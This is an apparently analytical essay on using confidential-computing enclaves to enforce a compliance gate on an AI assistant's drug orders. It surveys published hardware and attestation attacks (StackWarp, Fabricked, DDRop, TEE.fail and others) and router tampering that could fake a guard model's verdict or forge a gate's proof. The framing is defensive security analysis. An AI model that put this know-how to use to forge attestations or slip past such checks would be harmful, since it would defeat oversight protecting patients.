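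Even a hash may cover less than its designer intended. Private Processing hashed each file in a folder, then hashed the results in the order of the file names, but it left out the names themselves. Suppose a gate did this with two files, one called "current" that contains 0.75 and one called "previous" that contains 1.5. The folder's hash is

H(H(0.75) ‖ H(1.5))

If the operator renames "current" to "archive" and "previous" to "current", sorting by name still puts the contents in the same order, so the hash stays the same, but the gate now reads 1.5 as the current limit. Hess and colleagues recommended packing the folder into a single file that preserves the names. Meta has not resolved the issue and replied that these folders can't introduce unmeasured code. That argument wouldn't help a gate, because a dosage limit isn't code.

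Another flaw let the main service start even when a file didn't match its expected hash, because the checking program only printed an error. Meta fixed this, and the service no longer starts when a hash doesn't match. Trail of Bits recommends testing with deliberately bad inputs, which it thinks would have caught many of the 28 issues. For a dosage gate, such a test could load an altered limit and confirm that no order goes out.

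### Genuine evidence about the wrong thing

A verifier can receive an authentic attestation from unmodified software and still be connected to the wrong enclave. In WhatsApp's system, when the coordinating VM sent a request to the Output Guard, the host could redirect it to an enclave that writes summaries. Both enclaves were genuine and approved. Similarly, a pharmacy that accepted orders from any of a hospital's approved enclaves could take them from one that has no gate.

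The same weakness let clients accept software listed only in a test log that nobody monitored. Meta publishes the measurements of its approved software in logs run by an outside company, Cloudflare, so that researchers can find and inspect every version. Clients now accept only certain logs, which resolves the more serious problem. But Hess and colleagues note that clients still don't ask for a particular type of enclave, so a client can still be sent to the wrong approved enclave.

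Clients also trusted the version that AMD's firmware reported for itself. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could make it report a current version. Meta's fix instead uses the version in the certificate AMD issues for the signing key. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones but not newer ones, so old firmware can't produce a signature that matches a newer certificate.

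The GPUs had a similar gap. The VMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never verified its attestation, so a malicious device could have impersonated a GPU. If a gate got its verdicts from a language model, such a device could forge them. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says the VM now checks the GPU's attestation report at startup and shuts down if the check fails.

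Old software is harder to exclude, because its measurement remains genuine after someone finds a flaw in it. WhatsApp's clients originally accepted approvals of any age, so an insider could have brought back a vulnerable version. Approvals for VM software now expire after three weeks. A host could defeat expiry inside the VM by turning back the clock, so the VM now gets the time from an authenticated source at startup and then relies on a counter that the hypervisor can't influence.

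If the limit were part of the measured program, an operator could keep running the old gate, which permits 1.5, for up to three weeks after the change. That would be too long for the hospital, since the slow manual process in Sharma's example takes only 14 days. The pharmacy would have to remove the old measurement from its list as soon as the limit changed.

### Replayed and relayed evidence

WhatsApp's client didn't send a nonce, so the server could use the same report, and the key tied to it, for any number of connections. Someone who extracted that key from an enclave once could impersonate the enclave indefinitely from an ordinary computer. If a dosage gate had the same flaw, an attacker who stole its key once could keep sending orders in the gate's name. Meta now includes a random value from the client's side of each connection in the report.

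A fresh attestation report can still be relayed from another machine unless something ties it to the connection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of containers in enclaves, ties the report to a key when it issues a certificate for that key. The certificates are short-lived, and each renewal repeats the attestation and checks the measurement against the current list of approved software.

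*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to a single connection. In TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, the server can choose a new secret y for each connection and send the client the public value Y = g^y. The enclave's report contains the hash

b = H(role, group, Y)

where "role" marks the sender as the server and "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the exchange. The client computes b from the Y it received and compares the two. A report for another connection contains a different Y, so it doesn't match. The server's encryption software needs no changes, but the verifier has to trust the VM's kernel and a component that works out which connection each Y belongs to.

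The signed proof does not show who physically controls the machine. WhatsApp's client accepted any genuine AMD processor, including ones whose stolen keys can sign forged reports. Meta now records its processors' identities in an outside log, but Hess and colleagues consider this only a partial fix because outsiders can't verify the entries. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organization sign a certificate containing the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The verifier then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

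This would help a hospital that trusts its cloud provider and wants to be sure its gate runs there, but a dishonest operator could sign a certificate for a machine in its own back room.

### When the software changes after the check

Even a fresh report from the right machine describes the software only as it was loaded. Some systems therefore load and measure applications separately after startup. Hess and colleagues reviewed a proposal from Meta to place applications in containers inside the confidential VM. A program in the VM would measure each container and add the result to the attestation.

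The weakness is that the hardware no longer takes all the measurements. An application that broke out of its container could hide this by making the VM report false measurements. Hess and colleagues recommended that the VM refuse to load any package without a valid entry in the public log, so that even a package designed to break out would leave a record for researchers to find. They also recommended blocking containers from starting connections to the outside. These measures make a takeover harder, but the verifier still could not reliably tell whether one had occurred.

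### Users who never check

Someone also has to check the signed statement, and the Telegram demonstration by Jin and colleagues shows how easily that can go wrong. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and says the signed statement contains its exact response. But the displayed answer begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole".

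The signed and displayed answers give much the same advice, and their wording probably differs because the agent wrote its answer once for the signature and again for the user. A user who hashed the displayed answer would find that it didn't match the signed hash, even though nobody had tampered with anything. The agent's note, "tee_verified: true", would not reveal this mismatch. It is only text from the agent, and a dishonest developer's agent could write it without using an enclave.

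In the demonstration, the user receives the answer first and can then ask for the full proof. Discovering that the proof is invalid is little help to someone who has already invested the money or to a pharmacy that has already dispensed the drug.

### Sending nothing until the check succeeds

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that requires verification before any data is sent. AEGIS is a router, a service that passes requests from AI agents to model providers. OpenRouter, which connected the gate in Proof-of-Guardrail to Llama Guard, is also a router. An ordinary router decrypts every message it handles, so a malicious one can copy passwords, rewrite tool calls, or replace a software package with a harmful one with a similar name. It can also change only messages that contain a certain keyword, so tests are unlikely to reveal the changes.

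AEGIS puts only the code that handles messages into an enclave. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay on the untrusted host. The enclave forwards messages without changing them, and its measured program contains the list of permitted destinations, so the host can choose among those but can't add others.

A small program on the client's computer, called the sidecar, does the checking:

1. Before first use, the client or its coding agent reviews the enclave's source code, rebuilds it and stores the resulting measurement. The operator must also have recorded the signed build in a public log.
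2. At the start of each session, the sidecar sends a nonce and receives a signed report.
3. It checks the signature and confirms that debugging is off. It then compares the report with the stored measurement, the nonce and the certificate of the current connection.
4. If everything matches, it sends the request and the login credential. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Xie and colleagues contrast this with routers that attach a signed receipt to each response. By the time the client can check a receipt, the router has already seen the request. A receipt can also arrive too late to protect a streamed response, because a coding agent may act on the first piece before the last arrives. In AEGIS, the verified connection protects each piece separately.

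The host could still switch the client to another machine between the check and the first request. To prevent this, the sidecar accepts only the certificate it has just verified. In a test with a substituted certificate, the connection failed before the other machine received any request. AEGIS doesn't repeat the attestation during a session, but if the enclave restarts with a new certificate, the client has to verify it again.

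All the router attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same forwarding code outside an enclave. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. The trusted forwarding code is 851 lines long, which is short enough to make the review in the first step realistic. When the team planted ten security faults in a small test version, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but finding planted faults is easier than showing that a program has none.

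AEGIS delivers a model's output unchanged but is not a compliance gate. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest, so if the model orders 1.5, AEGIS delivers that order. A gate that consults an outside guard model could use AEGIS to stop the router from changing the guard model's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", but the provider could still run the wrong model.

A pharmacy that accepts orders only over a session bound to the gate's attestation applies the same rule, so no order gets through if the check fails or nobody performs it. The hospital would have to send the pharmacy the new measurement before putting each updated gate into service, or the pharmacy would reject every order from that gate, including the correct ones.

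## Processor flaws that a hostile host can use

A pharmacy that accepts orders only from an attested gate relies on the processor to keep the host out of the gate and to sign true reports about it. In 2026, researchers published six attacks on AMD's confidential VMs, each of which defeats at least one of these protections. All six require control of the host and run in software, without physical tampering with the chip or its memory.

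Few people have that much access. SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* says the likely attackers are a cloud provider's rogue employees and skilled intruders in its systems, and considers real attacks improbable. But a gate meant to bind the operator faces an adversary who has controlled the host from the first day. The enclave is supposed to keep out exactly this attacker, whereas anyone who controls the host of an ordinary server has arguably already compromised it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) points out that AMD's own documents treat both the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware as untrusted.

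The consequences for a gate depend on what the attack breaks. If it breaks secrecy, the gate's keys can leak. If it breaks the integrity of execution, the gate can return a wrong verdict even when the correct program is running. If it breaks attestation, the operator can show a valid proof for a gate that isn't running.

### Skyfall and the gate's keys

A gate holds some secrets, though the vincristine limit isn't one of them. It needs a key for its session with the pharmacy and may need one to sign orders. In a design like Airlock, it also keeps the real login credentials. Skyfall, an attack by a team at ETH Zurich and Google, can expose such keys to anyone who controls the hypervisor.

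Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. To find an entry quickly, AMD's chips first compare a short fingerprint of its address and check the full address afterwards. *SKYFALL* explains that two addresses can share a fingerprint, so the processor may briefly work with data that the running program has no right to read. Attacks disclosed in July 2025 had already used this kind of leak, and Skyfall exploits gaps in the defenses against them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, part of the VM's saved state stays in the cache without the usual cleanup.

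The team recovered the contents of a VM's registers and a disk-encryption key. To make the key easier to capture, they changed the test VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead advance the VM in small steps until the key appeared.

With the gate's signing key, the operator could order 1.5 milligrams from any computer, and the gate would have no record of the order.

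### StackWarp and the gate's verdict

A running program uses a region of memory called the stack to hold its current function's working data and the address where it should continue when the function ends. The stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that a host can move this pointer inside a confidential VM.

The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading, which lets one physical core run two streams of instructions at once. The host runs its own code beside the VM on the same core and changes an undocumented setting that both share. Because the processor doesn't synchronize the change correctly, the host can shift the VM's stack pointer by a predictable amount without decrypting any memory.

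After such a shift, a program works with the wrong data or continues in the wrong place. A gate could in principle compare a dose with a number other than 0.75, or find that an order is too high and then run the code that permits it. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack a compliance gate, but they did get past a password check for remote login, gain administrator rights, and run code in the VM's kernel. Kernel access is enough to rewrite a gate. They also recovered a private RSA key, which shows that an attack on integrity can expose secrets too. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering the key took only one faulty signature.

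The setting exists on all AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, the five generations sold since 2017, but only Zen 3 and later support SEV-SNP. This is probably why AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the older EPYC 7001 and 7002 server chips as unaffected. AMD fixed the flaw by updating its microcode, the low-level code inside the processor.

Turning off multithreading also blocks the attack, though it usually reduces performance somewhat. A verifier can require this because the attestation report shows whether the VM's settings allow multithreading.

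### Four attacks on the processor that signs the reports

AMD's chips contain a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which carries out much of SEV-SNP. It sets up the table of page ownership described earlier. When a confidential VM starts, the PSP measures it and stores the result in a protected page along with the VM's settings. It later signs reports based on that page.

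Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all make the PSP read or write the wrong data. Its firmware and signing key remain genuine, but the host can then change the protected page.

The host can then copy the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one. If the operator runs a gate that permits everything, the pharmacy still receives a fresh report, signed by a real AMD processor, with the measurement of the approved gate and the key of the current session. All the checks described earlier pass, so the pharmacy accepts the overdose order.

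The host can also switch on debug mode in a VM whose owner has forbidden it. Debug mode, which is meant to let developers look inside a VM, lets the host have the PSP decrypt and change the VM's memory. The operator could read the gate's keys or replace 0.75 with 1.5 while the gate runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host can do this after attestation, so the report the pharmacy checked may have been true when the PSP signed it but not afterward.

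Fabricked works while the server starts. The parts of an AMD chip communicate over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric, and the motherboard's firmware configures some of its routes because every board is different. The PSP is supposed to prevent misuse of these routes. Schlüter and colleagues showed that malicious firmware could leave them unlocked and redirect the PSP's writes so that they were lost. The ownership table was then never set up properly, although SEV-SNP reported a successful start. The attack works every time and requires neither physical access nor code inside the victim's VM, but the attacker must control both the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware.

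The BreakFAST attack requires control of only the hypervisor. The PSP carries out certain memory operations at the hypervisor's request, with the highest privileges on the chip. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde redirected a memory address to an internal device, so the PSP wrote the attacker's values into settings that the hypervisor isn't allowed to change. They used this to disable the check that keeps other devices out of a confidential VM's memory. The whole attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

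Staleus also needs only control of the hypervisor, but it exploits caching instead of redirecting anything. A chip's components normally check the caches before main memory, because the newest copy of a piece of data is often only in a cache. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), a page on the ETH Zurich researchers' site about this family of attacks, explains that a hypervisor could turn off this check for the PSP. The PSP would then read outdated data, and the processor could overwrite what the PSP had just written. The researchers used this to forge the protected page and turn on debug mode.

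Mior, published in November, also attacks the startup process. The researchers, also at ETH Zurich, redirected the PSP's writes into the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the PSP reads values back to check that they were written, and the card could return those values. Startup finished without errors, but part of the real ownership table stayed uninitialized. The debug attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, even with an optional AMD feature turned on that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

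Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the motherboard's firmware), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The last condition is probably easy to meet on a server that runs language models.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) had already broken the ownership table on all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP. That makes five attacks on the PSP's work in little more than a year. A fix for one doesn't stop the next, and Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked. Giersfeld and colleagues regard narrow fixes as stopgaps and argue for deeper changes to the design. They attribute the problem partly to the PSP using its full privileges even for tasks that don't need them.

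### Which fixes have reached machines

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors | What fails | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Secrecy | Microcode dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Zen 1 to 5, of which Zen 3 to 5 support SEV-SNP | Integrity, and secrecy as a result | Microcode in July 2025; platform firmware from June to December 2025 |
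| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Confirmed on Zen 5; AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and 4 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware updates; advisory in April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 4 and 5 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Acknowledged as two flaws; advisory in May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 4 and 5 | Secrecy and integrity, through forged VM data | Acknowledged as in scope; advisory issued |
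| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a plug-in device | Confirmed on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

The platform firmware in the table goes to server makers first. Each maker then prepares a BIOS update for its own machines, and the operator has to install it and restart the server. AMD's dates therefore show when a fix became available, not how many servers have it.

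By December 2026, operators have had more than a year to install the StackWarp fix. The Fabricked fix for EPYC 7003 processors has been available for almost a year; *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a list by the server maker Thomas-Krenn, dates it to December 15, 2025. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior only this month, so servers that depend on it are unlikely to be protected yet. The equivalent package for Skyfall was due in November, which leaves little time for testing and installation.

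AMD's severity scores may also delay updates, because a hospital that installs them in order of severity could leave the flaws that matter most to its gate until last. StackWarp scores 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the scale and 4.6 on a newer one, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives Fabricked 5.9. By comparison, the flaw in vLLM's video decoder scored 9.8. One reason for the low scores is that the attacker must already have administrator rights on the host. This requirement reduces the risk from outsiders but not from a dishonest operator, who already has those rights. AMD also scored StackWarp as causing no loss of confidentiality and only a small loss of integrity, which is hard to reconcile with its use to steal a private key and run code in the kernel.

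A dishonest operator may not want the fix and could keep an old server in use because it is vulnerable. AMD's updates protect the pharmacy from that operator only if the pharmacy refuses orders from machines that lack the updates.

### Refusing unpatched machines

The pharmacy can do this because an AMD attestation report includes version numbers for the processor's microcode and security firmware. AMD publishes the lowest value that contains each fix. For StackWarp, a verifier should require at least these microcode values, which are written in base 16:

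| Processor | Lowest safe value |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003, Milan | DE |
| EPYC 7003, Milan-X | 47 |
| EPYC 9004, Genoa | 56 |
| EPYC 9004, Genoa-X | 51 |
| EPYC 9004, Bergamo | 1B |
| EPYC 9005, Turin | 51 |
| EPYC 9005, Turin Dense | 4E |

The verifier has to know which processor produced a report, because the value 51 is acceptable from a Turin processor but means that the fix is missing on a Genoa processor. For Fabricked, the verifier has to check the version of the SEV-SNP firmware, which must be at least 1D on EPYC 7003 chips. AMD also assigns some fixes a mitigation bit, which shows whether the fix is active.

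Version checks are useful even against attacks that forge reports. In the published demonstrations, the attackers changed what the PSP reported about a VM, but the PSP still ran genuine firmware. Old AMD firmware can't derive the signing keys of newer versions, so a forged report from an unpatched server should still show the outdated firmware version. The pharmacy can then reject the report without knowing that the measurement is false.

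This reasoning is weaker if an attacker can replace the low-level code. Researchers at Google found a flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode. AMD fixed it with new microcode, but some platforms also needed a firmware update before a verifier could tell from the attestation whether a machine had the fix. A similar gap remains for StackWarp on the EPYC 8004 series, for which AMD's bulletin gives a fix but no attestation value.

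A version check cannot exclude a flaw that has no fix yet. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, about four months before the date of the EPYC 7003 fix. During that time, even the newest firmware was vulnerable, so the pharmacy had no fixed version to require. StackWarp worked on fully patched Zen 5 processors when researchers found it. Someone who discovers such a flaw and keeps it secret can use it for much longer.

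The check also doesn't protect secrets that have already leaked. If the operator stole the gate's signing key in October and installed the update in November, the machine would pass the check in December while the operator continued to sign its own orders with the stolen key. When the pharmacy raises its minimum version, it should also reject the gate's old keys and accept only new ones created on patched machines.

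Raising the minimum can also cut off honest hospitals. If the pharmacy required the Mior fix before a hospital's server maker had released it, the pharmacy would reject every order from that hospital's gate. The hospital would need another way to order the drug in the meantime, ideally with a pharmacist checking each dose by hand.

### Why a smaller gate helps only a little

A minimal enclave program like Sharma's leaves fewer software bugs for an intruder to exploit, but the attacks on the PSP don't rely on bugs in the victim's program. BreakFAST requires no prior knowledge of the VM it attacks, according to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), and Staleus doesn't need the VM to be running any particular code. If the operator forges an attestation, the approved gate may not be running, so the size and quality of its code make no difference. A machine-checked proof of that code wouldn't help either,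 because such proofs assume the processor executes the code correctly.

A small program has some advantages against StackWarp and Skyfall. Two of the StackWarp demonstrations targeted a remote login service and a tool for gaining administrator rights, and a gate's VM could run without either. A gate that holds fewer keys would also expose fewer to Skyfall. But even a tiny program uses a stack, and any key it uses has to pass through the processor.

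Giving the gate its own confidential VM has the same limitation if both VMs run on one AMD server. They depend on the same PSP, so an operator who can break into one can also break into the other.

### Intel and Arm

Intel's TDX has fewer known attacks of this kind. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes one from an ETH Zurich team, Heckler, which works against both TDX and SEV-SNP. A malicious hypervisor sends a confidential VM interrupts, which normally tell a program to stop and handle an event. Sent at the wrong moment, they change the program's data or the order in which it runs, breaking both secrecy and integrity. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November. Intel and AMD together published more than 50 advisories that month, covering over 200 flaws, and some fixes were still pending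 or unavailable. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with brief access to the server's memory modules can also forge TDX attestation.

Some of AMD's problems come from its design. Staleus doesn't apply to TDX or Arm CCA because neither relies on a separate security processor the way SEV-SNP does. Intel supplies signed software to configure each type of motherboard, whereas AMD lets the board's maker set many of the routes and has the PSP check them afterwards. That may make an attack like Fabricked harder on Intel's chips.

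Intel's better record may also reflect how little researchers can see. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's checks too, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD, which publishes documentation and some of its source code. According to XCA, it is still unknown whether Intel or Arm chips have flaws like the one behind BreakFAST.

Researchers have published fewer attacks on Arm CCA, mainly because they have had so little hardware to attack. Schlüter and colleagues described it as specified but not yet deployed. A hospital that chose CCA today would avoid the published AMD attacks, but it would be relying on hardware that few outsiders have been able to test.

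## Physical attacks and the operator who owns the machine

AMD can patch the flaws that a hostile host exploits, and the pharmacy can refuse orders from machines that lack the patches. Neither measure helps much against someone who opens the server and attaches a device to its memory. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks of this kind, all of which exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000.

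### Why encrypted memory is exposed on the bus

A server's memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. Data travels between these modules and the processor over wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before it leaves the chip, so for data P at address a, under a key K, the module stores

C = E(K, a, P)

Current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

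An attacker who watches the bus can therefore recognize repeats. Suppose a gate writes either "permit" or "deny" to the same address after each check. The attacker sees only two ciphertexts there, and can tell which is which without K after learning the outcome of one order. This works only for data with few possible values, since a long random number almost never repeats. But programs often process a secret key in small pieces, and the repeats can then reveal it piece by piece.

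The memory encryption lacks freshness, meaning it does not guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. An attacker who can also interfere with the bus can therefore replay old data, as a host could before SEV-SNP, and restore the old limit of 1.5.

Enclaves prevent the host's software from exploiting this directly. SEV-SNP blocks software from overwriting the ciphertext. Wilke's dissertation explains that TDX and SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, also block software from reading it. But the processor enforces these rules, so they don't stop a device on the bus, which is outside the processor.

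Intel's SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption than the server version. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the server version a step back, made to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

### What the four attacks obtained

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine.

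WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, reads encrypted data without changing it. According to Intel (2025), the team matched ciphertexts with their plaintexts, which allowed attacks on SGX's attestation keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that extracting a signing key took less than 45 minutes. With that key, the team forged attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves for privacy, and received a secret that its members share.

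Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that the attacker can switch on at a chosen moment. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. This gave the team read and write access to memory protected by SGX, and the attack also breaks SEV-SNP. KU Leuven (2025) says the attack leaves no trace.

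Those two attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. With TEE.fail, the WireTap team extended its method to DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted the key that certifies the attestations of a fully updated Intel machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes three minutes for this, while the Ritual engineer gives about 15.

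Chuang and colleagues also took signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These chips can hide a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the bus.

SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that the Battering RAM researchers thought a more advanced device could attack DDR5 too. In September 2026, they and several colleagues demonstrated such an attack, called DDRop. It makes a memory module silently discard chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading the old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

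De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to start a VM of their own and replace its measurement with that of a trusted VM. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report for the wrong program. They also switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored its original state, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had a 50 percent chance of success.

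| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker does on the bus | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Secrecy, and attestation as a result |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses | Secrecy and integrity |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Secrecy, and attestation as a result |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on TDX |

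TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software, which a dishonest operator already has.

### A valid proof with no gate behind it

The most important result for gates is Chuang and colleagues' use of their stolen key against NVIDIA's confidential computing. A verifier checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. The team forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any enclave, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

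The team didn't attack a compliance gate, but an operator could use the same method against one by signing a report that combines the approved gate's measurement with the public key of an ordinary program. All the pharmacy's checks would pass, as with the forged AMD reports described earlier, but here the order for 1.5 milligrams could come from a computer with no enclave. A proof for a single answer, like those in Proof-of-Guardrail, would be just as easy to forge if it relied on such a key.

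Requiring newer firmware doesn't help here. The forged AMD reports should still show that a machine is unpatched, but this key came from a machine at Intel's highest trust level. According to the Ritual engineer, the team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at that level.

An operator could also attack one server, put it back into service, and use its stolen key to sign reports for fake gates on any number of other computers. DDRop is more limited in this respect, because the forged report comes from a machine with the device still installed. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each processor has its own key, so a leak compromises only that processor's identity. But a verifier can't tell which processors' keys have leaked.

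Gates should also not share a secret key. All of Secret Network's validators, the computers that run the network, hold the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain that master key. If every hospital's gate signed orders with the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one server could sign orders for all of them. With a separate key for each gate, the pharmacy could reject the compromised hospital's orders and keep serving the rest.

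### Unencrypted parts of a GPU system

The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. Its memory may still be harder to attack than a server's encrypted memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100's memory sits inside the same package as the GPU, beneath dense wiring and protective layers. Reaching it means opening the package, which could easily destroy the chip, whereas a technician can reach a server's plug-in memory modules in minutes. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package.

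NVLink traffic leaves the package, so it is probably the more exposed of the two. If a gate used a guard model spread over several H100s, someone who could change this traffic might change the model's verdict. A guard model that fits on one GPU avoids the problem.

Blackwell encrypts both the memory and the links, but that would not stop the forgery Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, which did not require reading the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU. If the VM is compromised or fake, the GPU's protections help little.

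### Whether physical attacks belong in the threat model

Intel and AMD both say these attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against tampering or replay. It says it published these limits in 2021, and it declined to request a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that makes two addresses refer to the same memory.

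Intel suggests an optional mode that adds integrity checks to memory, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM. But that mode exists only on newer processors, and the researchers demonstrated Battering RAM on an older generation. The mode blocks the debug attack but doesn't stop DDRop from forging a measurement. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current chips, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

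For a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider, the companies' position is reasonable. The provider gains nothing from raising a patient's dose of vincristine. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and remove it, and several people might notice. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the gap barely matters for ordinary companies because they have a contract with the provider and can sue it.

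The argument for excluding physical attacks is much less convincing when the gate is meant to constrain the operator who owns the building, because the guards then work for the adversary. A regulator who asks for an enclave because it distrusts the operator gets one whose guarantees don't cover physical attacks, the operator's most direct option. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch among blockchain projects, many of which used enclaves to avoid trusting whoever ran the machine.

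An enclave still makes fraud harder for such an operator. One administrator can change a limit on an ordinary server in a few seconds, and the change might pass for a mistake, whereas installing an interposer is plainly deliberate. That may deter a hospital or an established company, but probably not an operator with a strong motive, a few trusted employees and its own server room.

Even in a guarded building, someone with authority may get in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. The Ritual engineer also suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for their processors, which a government could order them to hand over. If this speculation is right, a government could use those keys to forge a gate's attestation without touching the server.

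### Proving where the machine is

Since the protection depends on the building, a verifier could ask for evidence of which building the machine is in, but ordinary attestation doesn't provide this. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google's firmware for confidential VMs, which anyone can download. Someone could run it on a TDX machine in a basement and produce an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data center.

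The large providers handle this differently:

- Google's standard confidential VMs come with no signed statement that the machine is in Google's custody, although the engineer says work on one is reportedly under way.
- Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a VM runs in Azure. But Microsoft's own software sits beneath the customer's system, and outsiders can't confirm that it matches the published source code.
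- Amazon's Nitro puts the identity of the operator and the measurement under a single Amazon signature. This is the simplest to verify, but it relies entirely on Amazon.

Intel has published a more general mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Like Sakurai's certificates in *TEE Anchor*, it lets the owner sign a statement about a particular machine's identifier. Any hosting company could use it, but according to the engineer the tools have not shipped. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which the verifier keeps a list of individual processors in known, secure places and rejects all others. A key stolen from a server in someone's basement would then be useless.

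Like Sakurai's certificates, these measures help only if the party guarding the machine is not the one the gate is meant to constrain. To constrain the hospital, the gate would have to run in a building controlled by someone else, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the orders. The rest of the assistant could stay where it is, since the orders already cross a network to reach the pharmacy.

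If the pharmacy ran the dose check itself, it could trust the result without an enclave. An enclave would still be useful if the check needed patient records that the hospital didn't want the pharmacy to see. The hospital could then rely on the enclave to keep those records private on the pharmacy's machine, but only to the extent that it trusted the pharmacy not to attack the hardware.

Another option is to run several gates. The Ritual engineer observes that integrity improves when independent operators run the same program, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. Secrecy gets worse, because each operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak. The vincristine limit isn't secret, so the pharmacy could require approval from dosage gates at three separate operators, each with its own key. A single honest gate would then block an overdose, but a single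 gate that is offline or has an obstructive operator would also block correct orders.

### Revocation and tamper evidence

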